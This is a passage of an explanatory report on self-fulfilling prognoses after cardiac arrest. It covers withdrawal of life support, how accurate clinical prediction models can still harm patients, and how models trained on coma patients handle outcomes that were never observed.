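| "Highly malignant" EEG pattern | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| No response in the brain to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| Very high NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

About one in six of the patients who later recovered lacked these reflexes within the first week. One patient had two warning signs at the same time, but both had disappeared by the second week. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none recovered. That supports the two-sign rule, although with only 16 patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 21%.

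Goetze and colleagues also found some reassurance about withdrawal in the 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks. On every test, these patients had results as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment. Nerve stimulation produced no response in the brain in 48% of them, compared with 7% of those who did poorly and none of those who recovered. A statistical model built on the 101 included patients predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

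In one exceptional case, doctors withdrew treatment from a 36-year-old even though the model predicted only a 20% chance of a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues suspect that serious illness in other organs was the reason, but they did not study why doctors made individual decisions.

The German and Pittsburgh results conflict less than they seem to, because the German study included only patients who had been in a coma for at least three days. It therefore could not include the very early withdrawals that were common in Pittsburgh. Among the German patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, the median time from arrest to death was 11 days. Withdrawing treatment after a long wait and several bad test results probably prevents few recoveries, but the evidence for withdrawing it on the second day is much weaker.

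None of these studies completely removes the problem. The German doctors and families knew the test results, and a team that expects a patient to die may treat infections less aggressively or hesitate to start dialysis, even if nobody formally withdraws life support.

Similar doubts arise with other severe brain injuries, including brain haemorrhage and head trauma. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a scoping review, found that a poor neurological forecast was a central reason for withdrawal, but its influence varied by doctor and institution. Withdrawal often came within days of admission, when the outlook was still very uncertain. The review cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors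 delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

### Deciding under uncertainty

In 2009 the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson argued that doctors cannot avoid self-fulfilling predictions if they ever withhold or withdraw life support while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of surviving with treatment and none without it. If doctors stop treatment because death is likely, they raise the risk of death from 99% to 100%, and the prediction comes true partly because they acted on it. To avoid this, they would have to keep treating every patient until death was certain, which in practice would mean treating many patients until they died.

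Wilkinson concluded that a self-fulfilling prediction does not by itself make a decision wrong. A patient might reasonably refuse weeks on a ventilator for a 1% chance. Whether the decision is right depends on whether the chance was estimated carefully and whether the patient would have thought it worth taking.

He did identify several dangers. Doctors may not know how many patients would survive with full treatment, so they may believe the chance is 1% when it is really 10%. More patients in a group thought to have a poor outlook may then die. Doctors may also feel responsible for the deaths and be tempted to present the outlook to families as more certain than it is. He recommended collecting evidence carefully and being honest about its limits. Mertens and colleagues take a similar view of the bedside decision. They see the moral failure as pretending that the death was inevitable when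 the outcome was open until the decision settled it.

The argument depends on a reasonable estimate of the chance being given up, and the Pittsburgh experts could not agree on one for nearly half of the patients. A family can still decide well, but only if the doctor tells them that specialists might disagree. A family told "some experts would say one in twenty" might choose differently than if they were told "there is no hope."

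Continuing treatment also carries serious risks, including survival in an unresponsive state or with severe disability. In an Italian study where doctors had no active policy of withdrawing life support, 61 of 195 survivors (31%) were in a vegetative or similar unresponsive state six months later, according to Nolan and colleagues. In a northern European study, the figure was 1 of 243 (0.4%). Of the 101 patients in the German study whose treatment continued, 33 had a good outcome, 43 died within the year, and 25 were alive with serious disability, including 16 in the most severe category short of death.

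Surveys of seriously ill patients cited by Sviri and colleagues suggest that many people would not want to survive in that state. Elmer and colleagues also counted patients as having a good outcome if they left hospital conscious but dependent on others, so some of the recoveries in their study are lives that some patients would have refused. They stress that families can properly choose withdrawal when recovery is possible, and that the study's results do not show that any particular decision was wrong.

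Waiting for more certainty can also remove the option of withdrawing the ventilator, because a patient may start breathing unaided without ever waking. The brain stem, which controls breathing, withstands a lack of oxygen better than the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. Some doctors call the period before unaided breathing returns a "window of opportunity" for death, and Nolan and colleagues warn that this idea can create a false sense of urgency. Losing the option is a real concern for a family who are sure the patient would not want to live in a vegetative state, but it is a poor reason for a family who are unsure to decide on the second day.

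### How hidden errors affect new tests

Better tests would make these decisions easier, but Mertens and colleagues argue that self-fulfilling predictions distort research on those tests in three ways.

An old test's errors can make a new test look more accurate than it is. Suppose researchers are evaluating an EEG program and keep its results from the treating doctors. The doctors rely instead on nerve stimulation, which wrongly predicts that a patient will not recover, and they withdraw treatment. If the EEG program made the same mistake, the patient's death appears to confirm its prediction. Hiding the program's results does not prevent this, because the doctors withdrew treatment based on the old test.

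The size of this effect is uncertain. Nolan and colleagues report that nerve stimulation has a specificity of 99.7% to 99.8%, which implies two or three false alarms per 1,000 patients who recover. Mertens and colleagues cite a study that adjusted for withdrawal and estimated a false-positive rate of 7.7%, roughly 30 times as high. That estimate depends on assumptions about patients whose outcomes nobody saw. The German study found no false alarms, which favours a lower figure, but it included only 20 recovering patients with a usable result by day 14, too few to settle the question.

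Doctors may also see the results of the test under study. If they already suspect that a certain EEG pattern is a bad sign, they may withdraw treatment because of it, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm their suspicion. Only nine of the 73 studies in one review of such tests reported withholding the results from the treating doctors. Withholding them is often difficult. An EEG can reveal seizures that need treatment, so hiding it would be wrong, and nobody can stop a doctor from noticing that a patient's pupils do not react. Laboratories can more easily withhold blood results.

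Once a new test is in use, its false alarms enter the records that researchers use to refine it. An AI model trained on those records can learn to repeat doctors' past decisions to withdraw treatment as if those decisions were facts about the brain.

Mertens and colleagues recommend that researchers adjust for the old test's hidden errors, withhold results from the treating doctors where this is safe, and avoid training models on affected data. They also recommend removing a patient from the study if doctors ask for that patient's research results to guide treatment. But removing patients creates another bias. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors decide whose treatment to withdraw partly from the same signs that the tests measure, so the patients who remain are not typical. Data from countries where withdrawal is rare avoid this problem, though intensive care there may differ in other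 ways.

### What the guidelines require

The European guidelines deal with early forecasts mainly by requiring doctors to wait, generally until at least 72 hours after the arrest, before drawing conclusions about a patient's neurological outlook, even if some tests are available sooner. Doctors must first rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, especially sedatives. Even propofol, a short-acting sedative, usually has to be stopped at least 24 hours before the examination, and patients with kidney or liver failure may need much longer.

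If the patient is still unconscious, a poor outcome counts as likely only when at least two of six signs are present. Four are the signs the German study examined, but with a lower threshold for NSE. The other two are continuous jerking of the body for 30 minutes or more within the first 72 hours, and widespread injury on a brain scan.

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) allows doctors to use blood markers only in combination with other tests. The association's companion chart (2025) lists the tests and when each becomes informative, and several of these times are later than in Europe.

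| Sign of a poor outcome | European guidelines | American chart |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | From 72 hours, and both must be absent | From 72 hours, listed separately |
| No response in the brain to nerve stimulation | From 24 hours | From 48 hours |
| Burst suppression on EEG (bursts of activity between nearly flat stretches) | After 24 hours | From 72 hours, without sedation |
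| High NSE | Above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours | Within 72 hours, no threshold given |
| High neurofilament light chain, another protein from damaged nerves | Not recommended | Within 72 hours |
| Number of signs needed | At least two | No minimum given |

PulmCCM's *Post-Cardiac Arrest*, a newsletter for intensive care doctors, calls the American list less helpful than the European procedure. The criticism seems fair, since the list gives no instruction for a doctor who has one bad result and several unclear ones. The European procedure at least makes clear that one bad result is not enough.

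Under the 2021 European rules, requiring two signs left almost half of patients without a clear forecast, and 21% of those patients recovered. The 2025 version therefore adds signs of a good outcome, such as a normal NSE level or a continuous EEG pattern. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review, estimates that this could reduce the uncertain group to 20–30% of patients.

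Good signs can also show that a bad sign is misleading. In one study that Nolan and colleagues cite, 104 patients had one bad sign and at least one good sign, and 33 of them (32%) had a good outcome six months later. A doctor who had stopped testing after the bad sign would have badly underestimated their chances.

The European advice is to keep observing and testing patients whose prognosis remains uncertain. In three studies, 22% to 34% of the patients who woke did so at least 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation, the last on day 23. Of these late wakers, 73% to 90% had a good neurological outcome. The chance of waking falls over time, so the advice does not require anyone to continue indefinitely.

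Doctors do not always follow the rules on waiting. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients who die after resuscitation do so before anyone can make a reliable forecast, and without having had the recommended tests. Some of these patients die of heart or other organ failure, which no waiting period would prevent.

Under the European guidelines, doctors should also separate the neurological prognosis from the decision about treatment. A decision to withdraw life support should take account of age, other illnesses and, above all, the patient's wishes. Withdrawal may therefore be right even when the neurological outlook is uncertain or good, and a bad outlook does not oblige a family to stop treatment.

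*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, separates the forecast of a patient's outcome from the decision to withdraw life support. An outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the forecast after 72 hours and gives no recommendation about withdrawal. But if the bedside team then withdraws life support because the forecast was poor, the patient's death does not show whether the forecast was correct.

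## How an accurate model can harm patients

A wrong forecast after cardiac arrest is dangerous because the patient's death hides the mistake. An accurate forecast can also do harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can describe past patients correctly, rank new patients even better once doctors start using it, and still leave patients worse off.

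### Rationing radiotherapy

In one example, a medical centre offers palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it. The centre decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Its researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so patients with them get a worse forecast and no longer get radiotherapy.

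Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from patients who were benefiting and still gives it to those who were not.

To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 20% without it. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model correctly predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The centre then starts treating only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

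| | Before (radiotherapy for everyone) | After (radiotherapy for slow tumours only) |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 patients with slow tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors among 500 patients with fast tumours | 200 | 100 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Another 100 people die within six months, and the model appears to have improved.

When a model has a single yes-or-no input, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of deaths among patients who had the worse one. (The derivation is in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues.) Before the change, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow tumours and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUROC was (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60. Afterwards, the shares were 300 of 400 and 400 of 600, so the AUROC was 0.71. The patients who lost their treatment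 already had the worse forecast, so their deaths made the ranking look better.

### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

The proof compares two treatment policies. The old policy treats either everyone or no one, and the new one treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. This definition is looser than the usual one, because a model that changed nothing would also meet it.

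When a model is used to reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, its predictions are always self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't worsen the chances of patients with either a good or a poor outlook. Using the model is harmful if the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions, even without the unusual fact that fast-growing tumours respond better. A model used to ration any treatment that works for everybody would meet them too, because patients with a poor outlook would do even worse without the treatment.

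Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on the old records, so a high AUROC in validation, even at another hospital, does not show that the policy will help patients.

### Calibration reveals the harm only once

At first, the problem is easier to detect by checking calibration than by checking the AUROC. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% do after the new policy begins, a gap that anyone comparing the two figures would notice.

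However, the usual remedy for poor calibration is to update the model. If the centre refits it to the new records, it will predict 60% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones, which matches what happens, and the AUROC is still 0.71. The refitted model looks better than the original on discrimination and as good on calibration. Yet the centre is still withholding radiotherapy from the patients who need it, and the lower survival predictions may even make that policy seem wiser.

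Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it alters what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such predictions, lists harmful self-fulfilling prophecies among their risks and cites evidence that these prophecies have affected survival by influencing decisions about resuscitation.

A second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues explains why good calibration can be a poor sign. For each group of patients,

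change in survival = (new treatment − old treatment) × (survival if treated − survival if untreated),

where treatment counts as 1 and no treatment as 0. For fast tumours this gives (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), a loss of 20 percentage points. For slow tumours it gives zero, because their treatment did not change.

A model that is calibrated on the old records predicts the old survival rates, so it can be calibrated under the new policy only if those rates stay the same. By the formula, they stay the same only if each group kept its old treatment or had a treatment that made no difference to survival. In this setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed survival rates.

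Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong. If the centre had instead stopped radiotherapy only for slow tumours, 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival. That is probably the best policy available in the example, even though survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the AUROC at 0.60 and the calibration perfect. A model that prompts serious illness conversations could also do a lot of good without changing who dies.

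### What a rising AUROC means

A hospital needs to know whose treatment changed to interpret a change in the AUROC. In the simple setting of the proof, the new policy changes treatment for only one of the two groups. The AUROC rises if the groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together.

| Patients the new policy treats | Old policy | Patients whose treatment changes | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
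|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Those with a poor outlook lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Those with a good outlook gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Those at low risk lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Those at high risk gain it | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital might use a model to select people at high risk of a heart attack for a new preventive drug. If the drug works, their heart attack rate falls closer to everyone else's, and so the model's AUROC falls. A hospital that took this lower AUROC as a sign of failure would withdraw a model that was saving lives.

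By the same argument, lost accuracy alone would not have justified withdrawing the University of Missouri's palliative care alert. The alert's failure to increase consultations was a better reason to withdraw it.

A falling AUROC can also be a real warning. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of death from pneumonia that researchers hoped would identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because hospitals tended to give them intensive care. Sending them home would have taken that care away. Their deaths would then have lowered the AUROC, because the model had predicted they would live, but monitoring would have caught the problem only after some of them had died.

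Life support resembles the radiotherapy example. Suppose a hospital supports every patient in a coma and then starts withdrawing support from those with a poor forecast. Hardly anyone survives withdrawal, so the AUROC rises, or stays the same if nobody with a poor forecast could have recovered. For example, say half of 1,000 patients have a good forecast and 60% of them recover, while 10% of the others would recover with continued treatment. If the hospital withdraws support from everyone with a poor forecast, 50 fewer patients recover, but the AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.86.

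In principle, hospitals could use this to detect lost recoveries, but few have the AUROC they would need, which must come from a time when doctors continued treatment for everyone. In most hospitals, doctors were already withdrawing treatment from patients with bad test results. "Harm" in the proof also refers only to the outcome the model predicts, so the definition excludes whether a patient would have wanted to survive with severe disability.

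### How far the result applies

The proof assumes one yes-or-no feature, an old policy that treated all patients alike, and the same mix of patients before and after. It also assumes that everyone follows the new rule. Real models may use hundreds of inputs, and doctors nearly always treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

The theorem about calibration could be weaker for models with more inputs. Two groups of patients might have the same predicted risk but respond differently to treatment. If a policy helped one group and harmed the other, the effects could cancel out, and the model would stay calibrated even though the policy had changed who lived.

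The harm also depends on how often doctors follow the model, so the danger is greater when a prediction triggers an action by default. If the radiotherapy centre's doctors followed the rule for only half of the patients with fast tumours, there would be 50 extra deaths instead of 100. In MARS-ED, doctors almost never changed their plans, so even a badly designed policy could hardly have hurt anyone.

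The researchers ran simulations to test whether the result depends on extreme numbers. They varied the share of patients with the feature, how strongly it predicted the outcome, how well the treatment worked, and how much its effect differed between the two groups. Harm and benefit matched the table in all of the more than 4,600 combinations in the preprint. Some models were both harmful and self-fulfilling even when the treatment effect was moderate and did not differ greatly between the groups. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

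The simulations show that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose the combinations themselves. They don't identify a hospital where a model has done this, but they do point to real scores with a similar purpose. In small cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect more treatment to be futile. If that expectation is wrong for some patients, checking the score's accuracy will not reveal the mistake.

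### Predicting what treatment would do

The centre used the radiotherapy model to decide whom to stop treating, even though it predicted only how long patients would live if the centre went on treating everyone. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that any model that ignores treatment has this problem, because its predictions hold only if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the past.

They recommend "predictions under interventions", which give a separate forecast for each treatment option. For slow tumours, the forecast would be 60% with or without radiotherapy. For fast tumours, it would be 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it. A doctor could then see which patients would be harmed by withholding treatment.

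Adding treatment to a model's inputs is not enough to forecast how a patient would do with and without it. In a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs has a predicted five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the answer about the drugs, the prediction drops to 8%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. The prediction is probably higher with the drugs because doctors had prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include.

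Limiting the data to treated patients does not work either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. These data cannot show what would happen to a patient without the machine.

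Reliable forecasts for each option require data on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment. The radiotherapy centre had treated everyone, so its records could not have shown that patients with slow-growing tumours do equally well without radiation. Randomised trials provide both groups, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Ordinary medical records cover more patients, but researchers must account for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, and some of those influences may not have been recorded.

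A doctor who gets a single survival forecast has to guess what treatment it is based on. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model was trained on patients who received minimal treatment, a very heavy treatment might extend the patient's life. But if the patients in the training data had already received the heaviest treatment, palliative care would be the better choice.

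In a simulation, a perfectly rational doctor combined the forecast with existing beliefs and then chose between two doses. The forecast improved outcomes when the doctor was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, because it corrected that mistake. But when the doctor's only error was about how earlier patients had been treated, the forecast sometimes led to worse outcomes than having no model. Perfect calibration would not have prevented this, because the doctor misinterpreted a correct forecast.

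The simulation used invented data, simple linear equations and a single forecast, and real doctors do not update their beliefs so precisely. Still, its results suggest that hospitals should take the easy precaution of telling doctors what treatment the patients in the training data received.

### Testing the policy

A hospital cannot tell from any model's accuracy whether patients do better when doctors act on its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give some caregivers, chosen at random, access to the model and compare their patients with those of the other caregivers. In the radiotherapy example, researchers would find 40% survival with the model and 50% without it, regardless of the model's AUROC.

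Small harms are much harder to detect than large ones. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%. For a fall from 50% to 48%, it would need nearly 10,000 in each group. Randomising clinics instead of individual patients raises both numbers. COMPASS-PC, the trial of default palliative care, is one of the few trials large enough to detect effects that small.

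Comparing patients' outcomes before and after introducing a model is cheaper, and it would probably have revealed a ten-point fall in survival. But other treatments and the mix of patients may change at the same time, so a smaller difference would be hard to attribute to the model.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, suggest two steps before a full trial. One is a silent trial, in which the model runs in the background and staff do not see its predictions. One such trial showed that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had become less accurate, partly because the new patients differed in age from those in the training data. But the radiotherapy model would pass a silent trial with perfect calibration, because the harm begins only when the centre acts on its predictions.

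The other step, off-policy evaluation, uses past records to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, recommends a related method called target trial emulation. Researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would ideally run, including the action a prediction triggers, and then reproduce that trial as closely as existing records allow. Both methods fail if the records leave out an important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

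According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance. Joshi and colleagues agree with them that this is not enough. The two papers are not fully independent, since van Amsterdam is an author of both and of *The risks of risk assessment*, but the radiotherapy example supports the point regardless of who makes it.

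Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials are too slow and rigid for models that keep changing. By the time COMPASS-PC has results, hospitals may want to use a newer model.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses data from a completed trial for patients who get the same prediction from the old and updated models, so that a new trial needs fewer participants. The weakness is that doctors might trust a more accurate model more, and so act differently on the same prediction.

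*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) allows for differences in trust. Its method uses an earlier trial to calculate a range for the average outcome under a new model, and assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than an incorrect one. In simulations based on bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the ranges were between 0.12 and 0.45 wide and always included the true value. The widest ranges, however, would be little help to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model.

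The method also assumes that a prediction does not change what it predicts. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a model's output does not affect whether a patient has pneumonia, but not for a forecast of death that may lead doctors to withdraw life support. If an updated model would change which patients have life support withdrawn, the hospital needs new evidence about what happens to those patients.

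## Models trained on coma patients whose recovery could not be observed

A hospital cannot easily get such evidence for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Training a model on past patients requires a record of each patient's outcome, which computer scientists call a label. Here the label is whether the patient would wake and leave hospital alive if treatment continued. When doctors have withdrawn life support, the label is missing, and no later test can supply it.

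Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, call this problem label indeterminacy. Some outcomes in the data can never be known, and every way of filling them in depends on an arbitrary choice or an assumption that nobody can check. Banks have a similar problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. But a bank can lend to a few risky applicants to see whether they repay, whereas a hospital can't decide at random who stays on a ventilator.

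### Ways to fill in the missing outcomes

According to Elmer and colleagues, most research deals with these unobserved outcomes by counting every death after withdrawal of treatment as a failure to recover. This assumes that doctors were right every time they withdrew treatment, so a model may learn when doctors give up instead of which patients can wake. If doctors tended to stop early with patients over 80, for example, the model would learn that people over 80 do not recover. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that developers contradict themselves if they assume doctors' decisions were perfect while building a model to improve on them.

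Another solution is to leave these patients out. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* describes a coma model trained only on patients who lived, so that it would not copy doctors' mistakes. But the model then has to make predictions for very sick patients after learning mainly from healthier ones.

Researchers can try to correct for this by reweighting the patients whose outcomes are known. They estimate each patient's chance of having a known outcome and weight the patient by 1 divided by that chance. If doctors continued treatment for only one in ten patients of a certain kind, that one patient counts as ten. The method works only if every kind of patient had a real chance of continued treatment and the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the patient's prospects. Schoeffer and colleagues found that their data met neither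 condition. Some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors practically never continued treatment, which left practically no patients of that kind to reweight. Doctors also acted on what families told them, which the data did not include.

A fourth approach is to ask experts how likely each patient was to recover, as Elmer and colleagues did. This assumes experts can judge something they have never been able to observe, and researchers must decide what to do when the experts disagree.

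Finally, researchers can look for patients whose treatment continued, which gives real outcomes but few of them. The statistical model that Goetze and colleagues built in Germany used 74 patients, only 20 of whom recovered well. In that model, the worst EEG patterns multiplied the odds of a poor outcome by about 27, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 3,640.

Because treatment continued, the German team could test patients' behaviour repeatedly. Adding the best score from the first 14 days raised the model's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.93. The first score did not distinguish patients who recovered from those who did not. At the Pittsburgh centre, treatment was often withdrawn too early for anyone to see whether patients' scores would improve.

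### Ten models from the same patients

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much the method of handling unknown outcomes matters. They had data on 2,676 patients from one American hospital, of whom 1,026 had a known outcome and 1,650 did not. They built ten models that differed only in this method. All ten were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, and they tested each one on patients held back from training.

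The paper describes all 1,650 patients as having died after withdrawal of life support. But 1,428 had ratings from the expert panel, which also reviewed hundreds of patients who died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, so the 1,650 probably include many such deaths. These patients' neurological outcomes are also unknown, but not always because of a doctor's decision.

| How the model handled unknown outcomes | AUROC where the outcome was known | Share of patients with unknown outcomes given a 1% chance or less |
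|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left them out and reweighted the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Counted them as no recovery | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used each expert's estimate separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the experts' average | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Used the highest estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Used estimates only if experts agreed which side of 1% the chance lay | 0.926 | 10.9% |
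| Used estimates only if all were 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| As in the row above, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models' AUROCs are almost identical, so the usual test would give a developer no reason to prefer one. But doctors often consider withdrawing life support when the chance of recovery falls to 1%. If a hospital applied that threshold strictly, one model would support withdrawal for about half of the patients with unknown outcomes, and another for fewer than one in 100.

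Part of this range comes from how the researchers converted the experts' estimates into numbers. The experts had picked from bands such as "1% to 5%", and the researchers used the top of each band. If two experts saw no chance of recovery and a third chose that band, the average is 1.7%, which is above the threshold. Using the bottom of each band would have made the predictions from models that used experts' estimates look more pessimistic, but nobody can say which conversion is right.

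For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, which the paper calls "no chance", while another predicted more than 10%. Much of this disagreement involved a rather crude method, which copied the outcome of the most similar patient. The model using it predicted more than 10% for 202 patients who got 1% or less from the model that counted unknown outcomes as failures. But two methods common in research also disagreed. For 111 patients (6.7%), the model that left out patients with unknown outcomes predicted more than 10%, while the model that counted those patients as failures predicted 1% or less.

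The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's predictions would not reconcile them. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third for chance of recovery according to one model and in the top third according to another. The models disagreed more about patients with unknown outcomes than about patients with known outcomes, which suggests that the missing labels caused much of the disagreement.

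For one patient, the model that used the highest expert estimate predicted a chance of recovery above 70%, and the model that copied the most similar patient's outcome predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the two predictions were reversed.

Suppose a woman has to decide about life support for her husband, whose records look like the first patient's. Depending on which model the hospital used, his doctor would tell her either that he will probably wake or that he almost certainly won't. The predictions differ only because of how a programmer handled the records of patients who had already died. A hospital would normally use only one model, so neither she nor the doctor would know that an equally well-tested model disagreed.

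### Scoring known and unknown outcomes separately

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each model two sets of scores. The study used 2,497 patients from the same registry as Elmer and colleagues. Outcomes were known for 1,068 "certain" cases and only estimated by experts for the other 1,429, the "uncertain" cases.

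For the certain cases, the researchers calculated the AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and the outcome, counted as 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery, so a lower score is better. For the uncertain cases, they measured how far the prediction was from the average expert estimate.

They then trained a series of neural networks, a type of learned model, to minimise

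error on certain cases + λ × average squared gap from the experts on uncertain cases.

When λ is zero, the experts have no influence, and a higher λ brings the predictions closer to theirs. A second setting gives extra weight to certain patients who did not recover. The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two settings, including these:

| Training | AUROC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
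|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

Using the experts' estimates in training hardly changes the AUROC, but it does change the predicted probabilities. Of the patients whose outcomes were certain, 68% recovered, so a model trained only on them tends to give uncertain patients a high chance of recovery, far above the experts' estimates. Including those estimates lowers these predictions, but it also lowers the predictions for patients who did recover.

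The loss of accuracy is severe. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient in the certain group would give a Brier score of about 0.218. Both models that used the experts did worse than that, although they were still good at ranking patients.

However, these neural networks probably exaggerate the trade-off. The strong version also gave patients who did not recover 32 times the weight of those who did, much as if poor outcomes were 32 times as common. That weighting alone would turn a true 68% chance of recovery into a prediction of about 6%. Shen and colleagues also trained another type of model, XGBoost, without this extra weight. In those models, adding the experts' averages reduced the gap from 41 points to 16 and worsened the Brier score from 0.120 to 0.173, a much smaller decline than in the neural networks.

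The models also had less information than the experts. They used nine early facts, including age, the cause of the arrest and how the patient moved in response to pain. The experts had also seen brain scans and EEG recordings. A model could therefore give two patients the same prediction even if a scan showed that only one had severe brain damage. With fuller data, a model's predictions might match the experts' judgments about uncertain patients without underestimating the chances of so many who recovered. Shen and colleagues suggest adding continuous EEG but have not yet tested this.

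A model can also get close to the experts without being good. The experts thought most of the uncertain patients had very little chance of recovery, so predicting a low chance for nearly everyone can produce a small gap. The XGBoost model that counted every uncertain patient as a failure had an average gap of 14 points, slightly smaller than the gap for the model trained on the experts' averages. The neural network gave low predictions even to patients whom every expert had put above 1% when the experts' influence on it was strong.

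An average gap is also a poor guide to the decisions that matter most. The difference between a 0.5% and a 3% chance is only 2.5 percentage points, but it could decide whether doctors recommend withdrawal. Scoring the two groups separately is still an improvement, because a hospital that saw only the AUROC could not tell that these models differed.

### Expert estimates in place of outcomes

The expert panel's estimates give researchers some information about patients they would otherwise have to ignore or count as having failed to recover. But most of these estimates cannot be checked. The experts had also trained in settings where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses, so they could agree with one another and still be wrong in the same direction.

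The experts often disagreed. In 271 of the 1,431 cases that Elmer and colleagues studied (18.9%), the experts' answers were at least three steps apart on the seven-step scale. One expert was more pessimistic than the panel's median in 9 of 12 cases, and another was more optimistic in 20 of 26. Yet the typical expert was "very certain" of each answer, so confidence is a poor guide to which expert is right.

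Averaging can hide this disagreement. Suppose one expert puts a patient's chance at 1% or less, another at 1% to 5% and a third at 25% to 50%. The average is about 19% using the top of each band and about 9% using the bottom, and neither figure falls within any expert's band. Shen and colleagues found that changing how bands were converted to numbers made little difference to how their models compared, but they rescored existing predictions without retraining the models.

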